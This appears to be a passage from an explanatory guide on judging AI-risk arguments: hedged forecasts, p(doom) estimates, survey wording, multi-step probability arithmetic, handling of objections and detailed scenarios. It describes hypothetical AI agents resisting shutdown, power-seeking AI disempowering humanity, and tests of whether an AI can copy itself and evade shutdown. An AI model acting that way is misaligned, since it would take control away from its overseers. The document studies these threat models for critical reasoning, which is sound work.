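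Human journalists also drop hedges. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026) corrects reports in the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, *Inc*, the *Daily Mirror* and the *Washington Post*. Several of these reports implied that the forecasters had been confident about 2027, but they had treated it as the single most likely year, or mode. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2028 and Eli Lifland's was 2031.

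A forecast's mode and median can differ by years without contradiction. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to 2026, 18% to 2027, 14% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and less to each later year. The mode is 2027, the most likely single year, but the median is 2029, when the total first passes 50%. The forecast also implies an 82% chance that the event will not happen in 2027.

Some of the reports compared the old mode with a new median, which exaggerated how much the forecasts had changed. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was the end of 2030. Comparing that with the old mode of 2027 suggests a delay of three or four years, but his median had moved by about two and a half. Some journalists also attributed the date on the project's website to Kokotajlo, though it was based on Lifland's parameters.

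The authors are partly to blame. They admitted that they had not displayed their old medians or new mode prominently, and they added a paragraph on uncertainty to the story's foreword. But the title still names one year, and many people who discuss the story have probably read little else. The *Daily Mirror* told its readers that an expert had revealed "exactly how long is left."

Sometimes an author's statements of the same forecast vary in strength. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* points out that some of Anthropic's statements, such as "we expect", sound like a probability above 50%, while others sound weaker. If the date passes without AGI, a forecaster who said 70% has made a larger error than one who said 20%. Readers can't tell whether Anthropic meant something closer to 70% or 20%, so they won't know how much to count a miss against it.

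### Are p(doom) figures more than guesses?

A stated probability would prevent that confusion, but it may also make a guess look like a measurement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They note that insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from the records of similar drivers. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate. Extinction from AI has no set of similar past cases and no reliable theory, so forecasters have to rely on their own judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers."

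Narayanan and Kapoor support their argument with figures from the four-month debate between specialists and superforecasters. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor also read the forecasters' written reasons and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer.

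They argue that a good track record doesn't solve the problem, because scoring rules barely penalize overestimating rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. The second would rate a one-in-a-million risk as 10,000 times as likely as it is. By their calculation, it would take around a trillion forecasts to tell reliably from Brier scores which forecaster was better.

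That number is so large partly because the calculation assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck hides the tiny difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough. A simpler test needs even fewer. If someone correctly gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events, there is only about a 5% chance that none happens. We can therefore detect overestimates of rare risks when there are hundreds of such risks to check, but human extinction is a single event.

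Narayanan and Kapoor also list reasons why the estimates may be too high. For example, people who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and stating a high p(doom) can signal commitment to a cause. They set aside the reasons why estimates may be too low, because they think those who want restrictive policies must carry the burden of proof. That is a defensible political principle, but it does not help estimate the risk. Aryeh Englander, a reader of their newsletter (then called AI Snake Oil), objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident in their own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase it.

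Defenders of p(doom) reply that people who drop the numbers are still guessing, and their guesses are harder to see. One person's "small risk" may be one in a million and another's 5%, so the two could seem to agree when they don't. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites two computer scientists, Roman Yampolskiy at 99% and Yann LeCun at effectively zero, a gap that adjectives would show less clearly.

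Numbers also let a reader check one belief against another. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million. They also give a 1% chance that an AI will escape its developer's control this decade, and say that such an escape would raise their extinction estimate to one in a thousand. If they stand by the last two figures, their extinction estimate should be at least one in 100,000 (1% of one in a thousand), ten times the figure they gave. A reader couldn't find this inconsistency if all three estimates were given as "very unlikely".

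But a number does not show what people disagree about. Field surveyed 111 AI researchers and engineers, about a tenth of those he contacted, and found that their beliefs fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that people can always switch off, and the other saw future AI as an agent that will develop drives of its own. In the same survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, so either figure alone is misleading about what these experts think.

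Both sides accept that some AI forecasts can be scored. Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of milestones, such as results on particular tests, but warn readers to check what the forecasters were asked. In 2024, more than 1,300 people on the forecasting site Metaculus together gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the estimate but thought it meant very little for policy.

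Their objection is strongest against a p(doom) given without explanation, and against treating the difference between 3% and 5% as meaningful. It is weaker as a reason to ignore the numbers, because a government that decides to do nothing has also made a judgment about the risk. An adviser can treat a p(doom) as a clear report of what one person believes, and then ask for the reasons.

### One survey, several headlines

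The most quoted figures come from a survey AI Impacts ran in the fall of 2023. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report answers from 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They worded the extinction question in several ways and gave each version to a random share of the respondents.

| What the question asked about | Median | Mean |
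|---|---|---|
| AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing the same outcome | 10% | 19.4% |
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction, if AI that outperforms people at every task exists | 5% | 9% |

A journalist could accurately report these results in several ways. The median researcher gave a 5% chance of catastrophe, but the mean was about one in six because a minority gave very high numbers. About half of those who answered one version of the question put the risk at 10% or more, while 68% of researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. In the first version, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points, so "researchers think there is a 5% chance" wrongly implies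 a consensus.

The answers also break a rule of probability. Extinction from losing control of AI cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general, because the general category includes it. Yet the group that read about loss of control gave higher numbers, perhaps because the question described a mechanism that was easy to imagine. No respondent saw both versions, so no individual made this mistake, but the wording clearly affected the result.

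Forecast dates depended on wording even more. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but when the question was about every occupation, the date was 2116. The answer format also mattered. For the same milestone, respondents who had to name the year by which they gave a 50% chance put it 17 years away, while the answers of those who had to give probabilities for fixed years implied 34 years. Answer formats have even larger effects in some polls of the public.

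Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections from researchers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part. He complained that some questions asked people to assume machines will one day outperform humans at everything, so almost any answer could support an alarming conclusion. His objection applies to the last row of the table, which has the lowest mean. Tim van Erven took part and regretted it, because the questions about extinction did not specify how it would happen. Grace answered that it is worth knowing whether most AI researchers think the risk is real, and that at least one survey should ask.

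Only 15% of those invited answered, and people with strong views may have been more likely to respond. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that the framing effects are evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts. The survey is also three years old, and the field has changed very quickly. It supports the modest conclusion that in 2023 a large share of the AI researchers who responded did not regard catastrophe as a fringe possibility, but it does not support using 5% as a measured risk.

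### How the structure of an argument produces the number

Some authors calculate p(doom) from the probabilities of separate events, and how they divide up the problem can matter as much as the evidence. If a catastrophe requires several events to happen, the author multiplies their probabilities. If any one of several events would be enough, the author works out the chance that none of them happens and subtracts it from 100%.

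| Structure of the argument | Calculation | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Six steps, all required, 80% each | 0.8⁶ | 26% |
| Six steps, all required, 90% each | 0.9⁶ | 53% |
| Ten independent routes, any one enough, 5% each | 1 − 0.95¹⁰ | 40% |

An author who calls every step of an argument "very likely" may mean 80% or 90%. If the conclusion depends on six steps, each judged assuming the earlier ones hold, its probability is about 26% at 80% per step and 53% at 90%. Ten independent dangers may each look remote at 5%, but together they give a 40% chance of disaster. In both cases, the total may surprise a reader who accepted each part.

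The best-known estimate of this kind is by Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he divided the danger by 2070 into six steps, each of which assumes that the earlier ones have happened:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building advanced AI agents that can plan strategically becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
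| Making them safe is much harder than making unsafe ones that are still attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of them seek power in ways that cause more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost almost all its power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities Carlsmith gave for each step of his argument yields about 5%. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Small changes to every step have a large combined effect. Adding ten percentage points to each (capped at 100%) gives about 13%, and subtracting ten gives 1.6%. Few people could say whether the right figure for a step like the third is 30% or 50%.

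Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people who estimate an event's probability by splitting it into many stages tend to get a number that is too low, an error he calls the "multiple-stage fallacy". They forget that if the early stages happen, the later stages are probably more likely too. They hesitate to give any stage 98%, even when that is the right estimate. They also leave out other ways the event could happen.

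His standard example is the statistician Nate Silver's analysis of Donald Trump in August 2015. Silver listed six hurdles between Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. Trump's nomination does not by itself prove that 2% was wrong, but the reasoning had a visible flaw, because a candidate who has survived three hurdles is probably stronger than he first seemed. If the chances had risen at each hurdle, from 50% to 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95%, the total would have been 14%.

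The objection does not show that Carlsmith's number is too low. He correctly stated each probability on the assumption that the previous steps had occurred, though it remains unclear whether he raised the later ones enough. People could also use the objection to dismiss any careful breakdown whose answer they dislike. Readers can still use it to check whether each probability in a list of steps assumes that the earlier steps occurred, and which routes to the same outcome the list leaves out.

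The arithmetic can also make the risk look high. *AI Survival Stories*, by Herman Cappelen and two other philosophers, lists four ways humanity might survive: science may hit a barrier, governments may ban the research, powerful AI may have harmless goals, or people may be able to detect and disable dangerous systems. Catastrophe then requires all four to fail. If each has a 50% chance of saving humanity, assuming the others have failed, the risk is about 6%. If each has a 20% chance, the risk is 41%. Carlsmith's list also makes catastrophe depend on everything going one way, but it leads the reader to doubt each danger, while this one leads the reader to doubt each means of survival. An easy way to test an estimate is to work through the problem both ways and compare the answers.

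An author who combines several people's estimates must also choose how to average them. If one expert says 10% and another says 0.1%, their ordinary average is about 5%, but their geometric mean (the square root of the product) is 1%. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay contest entry, Bates argued that "means are misleading" when a forecast multiplies several very uncertain steps, and put the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6%. A commenter replied that Bates was far too confident that the geometric mean was the right choice. Bates answered that the essay's footnotes had granted a reasonable case for simple averages.

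The right average depends on why the experts disagree. If one of the two is right and nobody knows which, the ordinary average is correct, because there is a 50% chance that the risk really is 10%. If both have the same evidence and each reads it with some random error, the geometric mean is more reasonable. Experts on AI risk seem to disagree about basic matters, such as whether AI will have drives of its own, which favors the ordinary average. A reader who finds a surprisingly low or high combined figure should check how it was averaged before looking for new evidence.

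### The case for plain speech

Some people who worry about AI think hedges and percentages do more harm than good. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares urged people to say what they really believe about the danger, the way one would raise an obvious and sensible concern. He argued that listeners notice embarrassment, and that a speaker who seems ashamed of a belief teaches the audience to think it shameful.

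The hedging experiments partly support him, since "might" and "there is some uncertainty" make an author somewhat less credible. Narayanan and Kapoor also agree with him on style, although they reject the substance of the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They called the statement "admirably blunt" and preferred it to what they regard as a charade of numbers.

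The same experiments give no reason to hide the uncertainty itself, because stating a numerical range barely reduces credibility. Extreme certainty may also put readers off. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's study, the original text that called its claims mathematical fact scored 3.42 for credibility, compared with 3.78 for the very tentative one, although readers found the certain text somewhat more convincing. The study was not designed to compare those two texts, and the certain one was almost a caricature.

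Critics of Yudkowsky and Soares object to the certainty more than to the tone. If Barnett and colleagues are right that the theory makes no testable predictions about today's AI, then nothing observed so far could justify the confidence in the book's title. Soares can reply that he is very confident and is honestly saying so. But his advice is easy to misuse, because someone who thinks the risk is 10% and borrows his phrasing will lead listeners to believe they think it is much higher.

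A speaker can be blunt about a risk while giving it a modest probability. For example, "I think there is a one in ten chance that this kills everyone, and that is far too high" states the stakes bluntly and gives a specific probability. Evan Hubinger's reply to Jacob Coxon took roughly this form. When a speaker sounds sure, the audience has reason to ask whether the speaker is sure that disaster will happen or sure that the risk is unacceptable.

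### Checking a hedge or a probability

It helps to check exactly which claim a hedge covers, because an argument can be careful about the uncertainty in one number and leave out the assumption that matters most. *AI 2027* presents its date as uncertain but expresses much more confidence that someone will eventually build superintelligence, so a reader who learned that 2027 was not its median forecast should not have concluded that the rest was equally uncertain. METR's confidence intervals cover the uncertainty in its measurements, but not whether its tasks resemble real work.

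Some hedged claims can't be tested, such as "AI may cause extinction within decades" or "AI could turn out to be fairly ordinary." A reader can ask what would have to happen for the claim to be wrong. If nothing could make it wrong, the hedge protects the author without informing anyone. Counting cautious words can't replace this check, since tentative wording had almost no link with accuracy in the ACE tournament.

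A reader can test a probability by asking what would change it. An author who has thought about a p(doom) of 10% should be able to name an event that would raise it to 20% and another that would lower it to 5%. The current figure has to be consistent with those answers. If the first event has a 50% chance of happening and would raise the estimate to 30%, then today's figure should already be at least 15%. Authors who can't name any such event may still be right, but their number reflects a general feeling, and new evidence is unlikely to change it. In a related request, Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to explain the process they used and the evidence they considered.

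Finally, the reader can compare an argument with its conclusion. Narayanan and Kapoor spend most of their essay arguing that nobody can estimate the risk, but then state that restricting AI development would probably increase it. An author alarmed about AI may similarly write "could" throughout a paper and "will" in its summary. In both cases the reader should trust the version backed by the argument, which is usually the weaker one.

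This check can mislead when an uncertain author makes a firm recommendation, as often happens. Such a recommendation does not require a confident prediction, because even a 10% risk of catastrophe can justify drastic action. An author has dropped the hedge only if they have become more certain about what will happen, not just more definite about what to do.

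## Checking how an argument treats objections

Long arguments about AI risk, whether alarming or reassuring, usually include an objection. Readers tend to take this as a sign of fairness, but its effect depends on how the author handles the objection. Persuasion researchers sort messages into three kinds. The invented examples below all make the same claim about AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own.

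| Kind of message | Example |
|---|---|
| One-sided: ignores opposing arguments | Future AI agents will probably resist shutdown. An agent that is off cannot finish its task. Almost any goal therefore gives an agent a reason to keep running. |
| Nonrefutational: mentions an opposing argument without answering it | Future AI agents will probably resist shutdown, because an agent that is off cannot finish its task. Critics reply that today's agents nearly always stop when a person tells them to. Developers should prepare for resistance anyway. |
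| Refutational: mentions an opposing argument and answers it | Future AI agents will probably resist shutdown, because an agent that is off cannot finish its task. Critics reply that today's agents nearly always stop when a person tells them to. But today's agents mostly do short tasks, and an agent halfway through a year of work would lose far more by stopping. |

### What answering an objection does to an audience

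In 1991 the communication researcher Mike Allen pooled the existing experiments and found that messages that mention objections persuade better than one-sided messages if they answer the objections, and worse if they don't. Daniel O'Keefe's larger 1999 meta-analysis of 107 studies reached the same result. Those studies had 20,111 participants, according to PsyBlog's *Balanced Arguments Are More Persuasive*.

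*Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (O'Keefe, 2002) reports separate figures for messages that answer objections and messages that only mention them. Answering objections had an average correlation with persuasion of 0.08 across 42 studies, which means a randomly chosen reader of such a message would be more convinced than a reader of a one-sided message about 55% of the time. Mentioning objections without answering them had an average correlation of −0.05 across the other 65 studies, and the equivalent figure is about 47%. The two results almost cancel out, since (42 × 0.08 − 65 × 0.05) / 107 is about 0.001. This explains why O'Keefe and Hoeken's later review has an average effect of zero for mentioning the other side.

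O'Keefe found that, outside advertising, answering objections also made a message more credible, while mentioning them without answering them made no significant difference to credibility. An advertisement that admits a flaw in the product becomes more credible but no more persuasive. The audience's education and initial opinion had little influence.

All of these experiments are more than 25 years old, and they used messages such as a shampoo advertisement and a speech about a local tax, so their results may not apply to legislators reading about extinction. The newer evidence on AI risk is limited but consistent with their results. People's p(doom) tended to fall in the AI Impacts polls that listed counterarguments without replies, and it rose at the Harvard event, where Soares could answer objections. But the polls and the event differed in too many other ways to show that the replies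 made the difference.

### Why a steelman is ambiguous evidence

A steelman is the strongest version of an opposing argument, which an author states in order to answer it. An author may include one after looking for the best case against a claim and finding that the claim held up, or because answering objections persuades people, and the passage could be identical in both cases.

O'Keefe regards this overlap as good news, because speakers who defend their views against objections, as theorists of argument say they should, do not usually become less persuasive. It is a problem for readers, because answering objections can help a false claim almost as much as a true one. In the forecasting tournaments, weighing conflicting considerations was only modestly linked to accuracy.

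When an author admits to having no good answer to an objection, the admission is harder to explain as a tactic, because unanswered objections make an argument slightly less persuasive on average. Authors can still gain from conceding something trivial, as advertisers do. An author who writes "I may be wrong about the exact year" concedes almost nothing. A much larger concession is "If AI systems learn to do AI research without people, most of my argument fails", from which readers also learn what to watch for.

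### Four checks

An author usually chooses which objections to answer, and can leave out the most damaging one. To check for this, a reader can take one serious critic, note which objection the critic puts first, and look for it in the original work. No author can answer every objection, so leaving out a minor one means little.

The next check is whether people who hold the objection would accept the author's wording of it. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a demanding version, the ideological Turing test, in which a writer has to state an opponent's view so well that readers can't tell the writer doesn't hold it. An adviser with only an hour can compare the author's paraphrase with the critic's own words. Critics sometimes reject a fair paraphrase because it makes their view look weak, so a specific error they point out is better evidence against the paraphrase than a general complaint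 that it is unfair.

A reply to an objection may offer evidence or merely restate the conclusion. It offers evidence if it gives someone who doubts the conclusion a reason to change their mind. Suppose the objection is that AI will spread slowly because hospitals are cautious. Replying that superintelligence will overcome their caution persuades only people who already expect superintelligence, while a count of doctors who use chatbots might also persuade people who don't. Analogies fall in between, because they show that a certain kind of thing can happen but not that AI is an example of it.

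Finally, a reader can ask whether any objection changed the conclusion. Someone who considers ten objections and ends with the same claim, stated just as confidently, either had an unusually good claim or was not really testing it. A finished text can hide such changes, since the author may have made them before publication. Older drafts and earlier debates are often public and show whether the claim was once stronger.

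### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

The most damaging criticism of Yudkowsky and Soares is Barnett and colleagues' point that developers will probably have a long middle stage to learn from, rather than a single first try. Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, made a similar point in a 2025 review of their book. Collier thinks their argument needs AI to become much more capable very suddenly, and that they do little to show that it will.

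They do answer the objection, arguing that methods that worked on weaker systems may fail once an AI can defeat humanity. They compare the problem to launching space probes, which nobody can reach to repair, and to running nuclear reactors and defending computers against hackers.

Barnett and colleagues would probably not accept this wording of their view, because a sharp line between "before" and "after" leaves out the middle stage they expect. The reply also relies on an analogy to space probes, which show that a first mistake can have severe consequences in some engineering problems. Whether AI is such a problem depends on how well lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones, and space probes provide no evidence about that. Records of whether a safety fix for one generation of AI kept working in the next would be much better evidence.

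Max Harms, a colleague of the two authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied to Collier that the argument does not need a sudden leap, because even gradual progress must include a first time that an AI could win. He is right, but his reply does not address how well prepared people will be for that first critical test. A surgeon's first solo operation is also a first try, but years of assisting other surgeons make it much safer than a beginner's would be.

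The thesis has one condition that the title omits. It covers only superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" and today's understanding of AI. This is a real limit, but it exempts only methods that nobody has yet, and the objections don't seem to have lowered the authors' confidence about existing ones.

Yudkowsky tested the claim by debating sudden against gradual progress at length with the economist Robin Hanson in 2008 and the AI researcher Paul Christiano in 2021. A short book for the general public has little room for such exchanges. The debates are a better guide than the book to how well the claim holds up, because an opponent chose the objections.

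### *AI as Normal Technology*

Narayanan and Kapoor say openly, in a note at the start of their essay on the Knight First Amendment Institute's website, that they are stating a worldview and have not tried to answer counterarguments point by point. Doing so, they explain, would make the essay several times longer. The critic who wrote *AI is Not Normal Technology* has remarked that the counterarguments could fill a book.

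The other side's most important objection concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, calls this its key disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor and says it is "something of a sideshow" in their essay. Narayanan and Kapoor grant in the essay that such a loop may be possible, but they predict that AI research will be automated gradually, with no single, discontinuous moment when self-improvement begins.

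The forecasters reject that wording and reply that their own model has no discontinuities either, because even a very steep exponential curve is continuous. They compare it to the face of Mount Everest, which rises gradually from one millimeter to the next but which nobody would want to ski down. The essay therefore argues against a sudden jump when its critics' claim is about speed.

Narayanan and Kapoor support part of their reply with evidence. They cite a study of more than a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. They also note that one design, the transformer, has dominated AI for most of a decade. Both facts suggest that more AI research might not bring proportionally faster progress, but they come from research by people, and the dispute is about research by machines.

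The main reply is that faster research wouldn't matter much, because the benefits and risks of AI come from its use in the world. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor add that the obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside the systems, so better technical design cannot remove them. The forecasters had already disputed this, arguing that AI companies are themselves heavy users of AI and face little regulation, and that a superintelligence could help remove outside obstacles, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape. The two sides disagree about whether a superintelligence could do this, and on this point Narayanan and Kapoor mostly repeat their position.

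To show how fast AI is spreading, the AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors used AI, but only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. Other uses included typing up dictated notes. Readers can look up both surveys to see what each counted as clinical use.

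The critics also fail the wording check. They disputed Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about AI and human forecasting teams partly by arguing that there was no reason for evolution on the African savanna to produce the best possible forecasting ability. But Narayanan and Kapoor's essay has a section arguing that biology does not set the limits of human ability, because people improve through tools and training. The two gave this misreading as one reason for not answering the critique point by point. They offered moderated conversations instead, having taken part in eight to ten over the previous year. The critics did misread the essay, but on a side issue, and this does not excuse Narayanan and Kapoor from answering the point about self-improvement more fully.

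One objection did lead Narayanan and Kapoor to qualify their claim. In a footnote to the guide, they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if someone achieves recursive self-improvement. This significant concession helps the reader because it identifies an event to watch for. But it is in tension with the main text, where they maintain that their thesis holds even if AI begins to improve itself. They also wrote there, in September 2025, that the field was nowhere near recursive self-improvement, a judgment readers need to check against later events.

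Readers who rely on summaries are unlikely to see a footnote. A favorable review in Jotwell, a website where legal scholars recommend new work, concluded from the essay's argument that new laws to prevent catastrophic harm from AGI would be premature. That conclusion depends heavily on self-improvement being far off, so an adviser who acts on it is relying on the essay's weakest reply to an objection.

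### Letting opponents choose the objections

Authors can let critics choose the objections by publishing their reviews alongside the argument. The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* routinely prints other scholars' comments with an article, followed by the author's response. Similarly, Open Philanthropy published outside reviews of Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI. The reviewers gave their own probabilities for the steps in his argument, and their overall estimates ran from far below 1% to well above 50%. A reader who saw only Carlsmith's 5% estimate would not guess how much the reviewers disagreed. Whoever commissions the reviews still chooses the reviewers, so it helps to check whether any of them rejects the conclusion.

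Opponents can also write together. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, sets out both positions in words that both sides accepted. They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until someone builds "strong AGI," and that strong AGI, if it arrived soon, would not be a normal technology. This locates the dispute more precisely than either side's own text does, by narrowing it mainly to how soon strong AGI will arrive and whether it can exist in the form *AI 2027* describes.

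AI systems may eventually help supply counterarguments. *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025) found that a debate between AI systems helps people judge controversial claims. Researchers could mark the factual claims in that study as true or false, which they cannot do with a forecast of extinction. Still, with this procedure a reader need not depend on the counterarguments an author selects.

### Eight weeks of organized disagreement

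The most thorough attempt to have opponents test each other's views on AI risk is an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran it in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the recruitment of 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" participants, whom staff at Open Philanthropy and others had recommended. Open Philanthropy also funded the project.

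The skeptics first read essays that make the case for concern. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group. They summarized each other's views and looked for "cruxes", events by 2030 that would change their minds about the danger by 2100. Moderators ran about 35 of these hour-long calls. Participants also argued on an online forum, and most skeptics attended question-and-answer sessions with AI risk experts. The group came up with about 250 possible cruxes, then made quick forecasts on 33 of them and more careful forecasts on the best four. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant 31.

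All of this changed their estimates very little. The table shows their probabilities that AI will cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilization by 2100.

| Group | Median, start | Median, end | Mean, start | Mean, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The skeptics' median moved toward the other group but their mean moved away, so the direction of their change depends on which average is used. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six credited governments and the public paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, which happened outside the project. Only one cited something a debate might have supplied, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared.

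In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg and colleagues asked both the concerned and the skeptical participants for the best arguments on each side. The lists mostly matched, but each group left out an argument the other had made. The skeptics' summary of the concerned case omitted the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that survival requires many things to go right. This argument mirrors the skeptics' own favorite, that extinction requires many things to go wrong. The concerned group's summary of the skeptics' case omitted the point that there is little evidence AI systems will want to harm large numbers of people.

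Another reader thought the result counted against the concerned side, reasoning that a long, complicated argument is probably not good enough if it fails to move people with excellent forecasting records. This has some merit, but the skeptics' arguments didn't move the concerned group much either, and several members of that group also had strong public records on short-term questions. The records don't clearly favor one side. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared superforecasters with specialists on 38 questions from the earlier tournament that had resolved by mid-2025, and found that the two groups did about equally well overall.

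The design also made large changes unlikely. The organizers chose skeptics who had put the risk below 1% in the earlier tournament, so most had already spent months hearing opposing arguments without changing their minds. Someone who gives a 0.1% chance of catastrophe cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising it above 1%, because 10% of 1% is 0.1%. A new participant with no settled view might have changed their estimate much more, as the newcomers at Harvard did.

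Adversarial collaborations elsewhere also tend to produce partial changes in belief. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars who had taken part in one said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% found the question complicated. Many of them came away with a clearer idea of when each theory holds.

The AI project produced the same kind of result, which may be more useful to a policymaker than agreement. Both groups thought AI would very likely exceed human performance in most cognitive work by 2100, with medians of 90% for the skeptics and 88% for the concerned group. They disagreed far more about when AI will replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median date of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the skeptics. Their estimates of the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years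 were closer, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics. Several skeptics also regarded a 1% risk as far too high, so they might support some of the same precautions as the concerned group.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI can copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. Such a finding would make the skeptics more worried, and its absence would reassure the concerned group. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The two sides mostly wanted different evidence. Skeptics gave the most weight to lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power, while the concerned group gave the most to progress in alignment research. An author who answers an objection with the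 evidence that persuaded their own side may therefore be sincere and still fail to persuade the objector.

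## Checking detailed scenarios

Authors can also make their case as a scenario, a detailed story of one way the future could go, with dates and events. Stories persuade only slightly better than other messages on average. But each detail added to a scenario tends to make it easier to believe, and also makes the whole story less likely to come true.

### Why detail makes a story believable and improbable

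Under the conjunction rule, two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is on its own. This is because P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), and the last term is at most 1. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a company builds superintelligence by 2035, and a 30% chance that, if it does, a rival country steals it. The chance of both is 6%. With ten more details, each 80% likely given the ones before, the probability of the whole story falls to about 0.6%.

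In a study published in 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested whether professionals follow this rule. They questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting conference in Istanbul in 1982. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion plus the suspension. Adding the invasion more than tripled the estimate, even though the suspension happens whenever both events happen.

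Analysts asked only about a suspension may not think of a reason for it. The longer version supplies one, the invasion, which makes the scenario more coherent. Analysts who had overlooked Poland should raise their estimate for the suspension to at least their estimate for both events together. The mistake is to rate the two events together as more likely than the suspension alone. Nobody in Istanbul could notice the inconsistency, because each person saw only one version.

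People sometimes judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone, which is impossible. Tversky and Kahneman found that people make this mistake much less often when a question asks how many cases out of 100 fit each description. A reader can apply this to a scenario by imagining 1,000 possible futures, estimating how many contain its first event, and then estimating how many of those also contain the second.

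Considering several scenarios does not solve the problem. In experiments that psychologist Philip Tetlock described in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, specialists on countries such as Canada considered detailed scenarios for the country's future. They then found so many of the scenarios plausible that their probabilities added up to more than 1, which is impossible for outcomes that exclude one another. Open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, were more prone to this than experts committed to one big idea.

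Suppose a reader gives a 10% chance to a catastrophe from AI, 20% to serious but recoverable harm and 70% to a good outcome. After reading a vivid scenario for each, the reader gives them 25%, 35% and 65%, which add up to 125%. Dividing each by 1.25 gives 20%, 28% and 52%, which add up to 100%. Most readers see a detailed story for only one outcome, so only that estimate rises, and they may never notice that the total is too high.

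### Stories about the reader's own life

AI systems can now write scenarios about the reader's own life. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a system that helps people write about their own lives after a policy goes wrong. Participants fill in a form about their circumstances. The system then writes an opening in which the policy's failure starts to affect them, predicts the consequences and works out a plot. As participants continue the story, it suggests the next few words, which they can accept or ignore.

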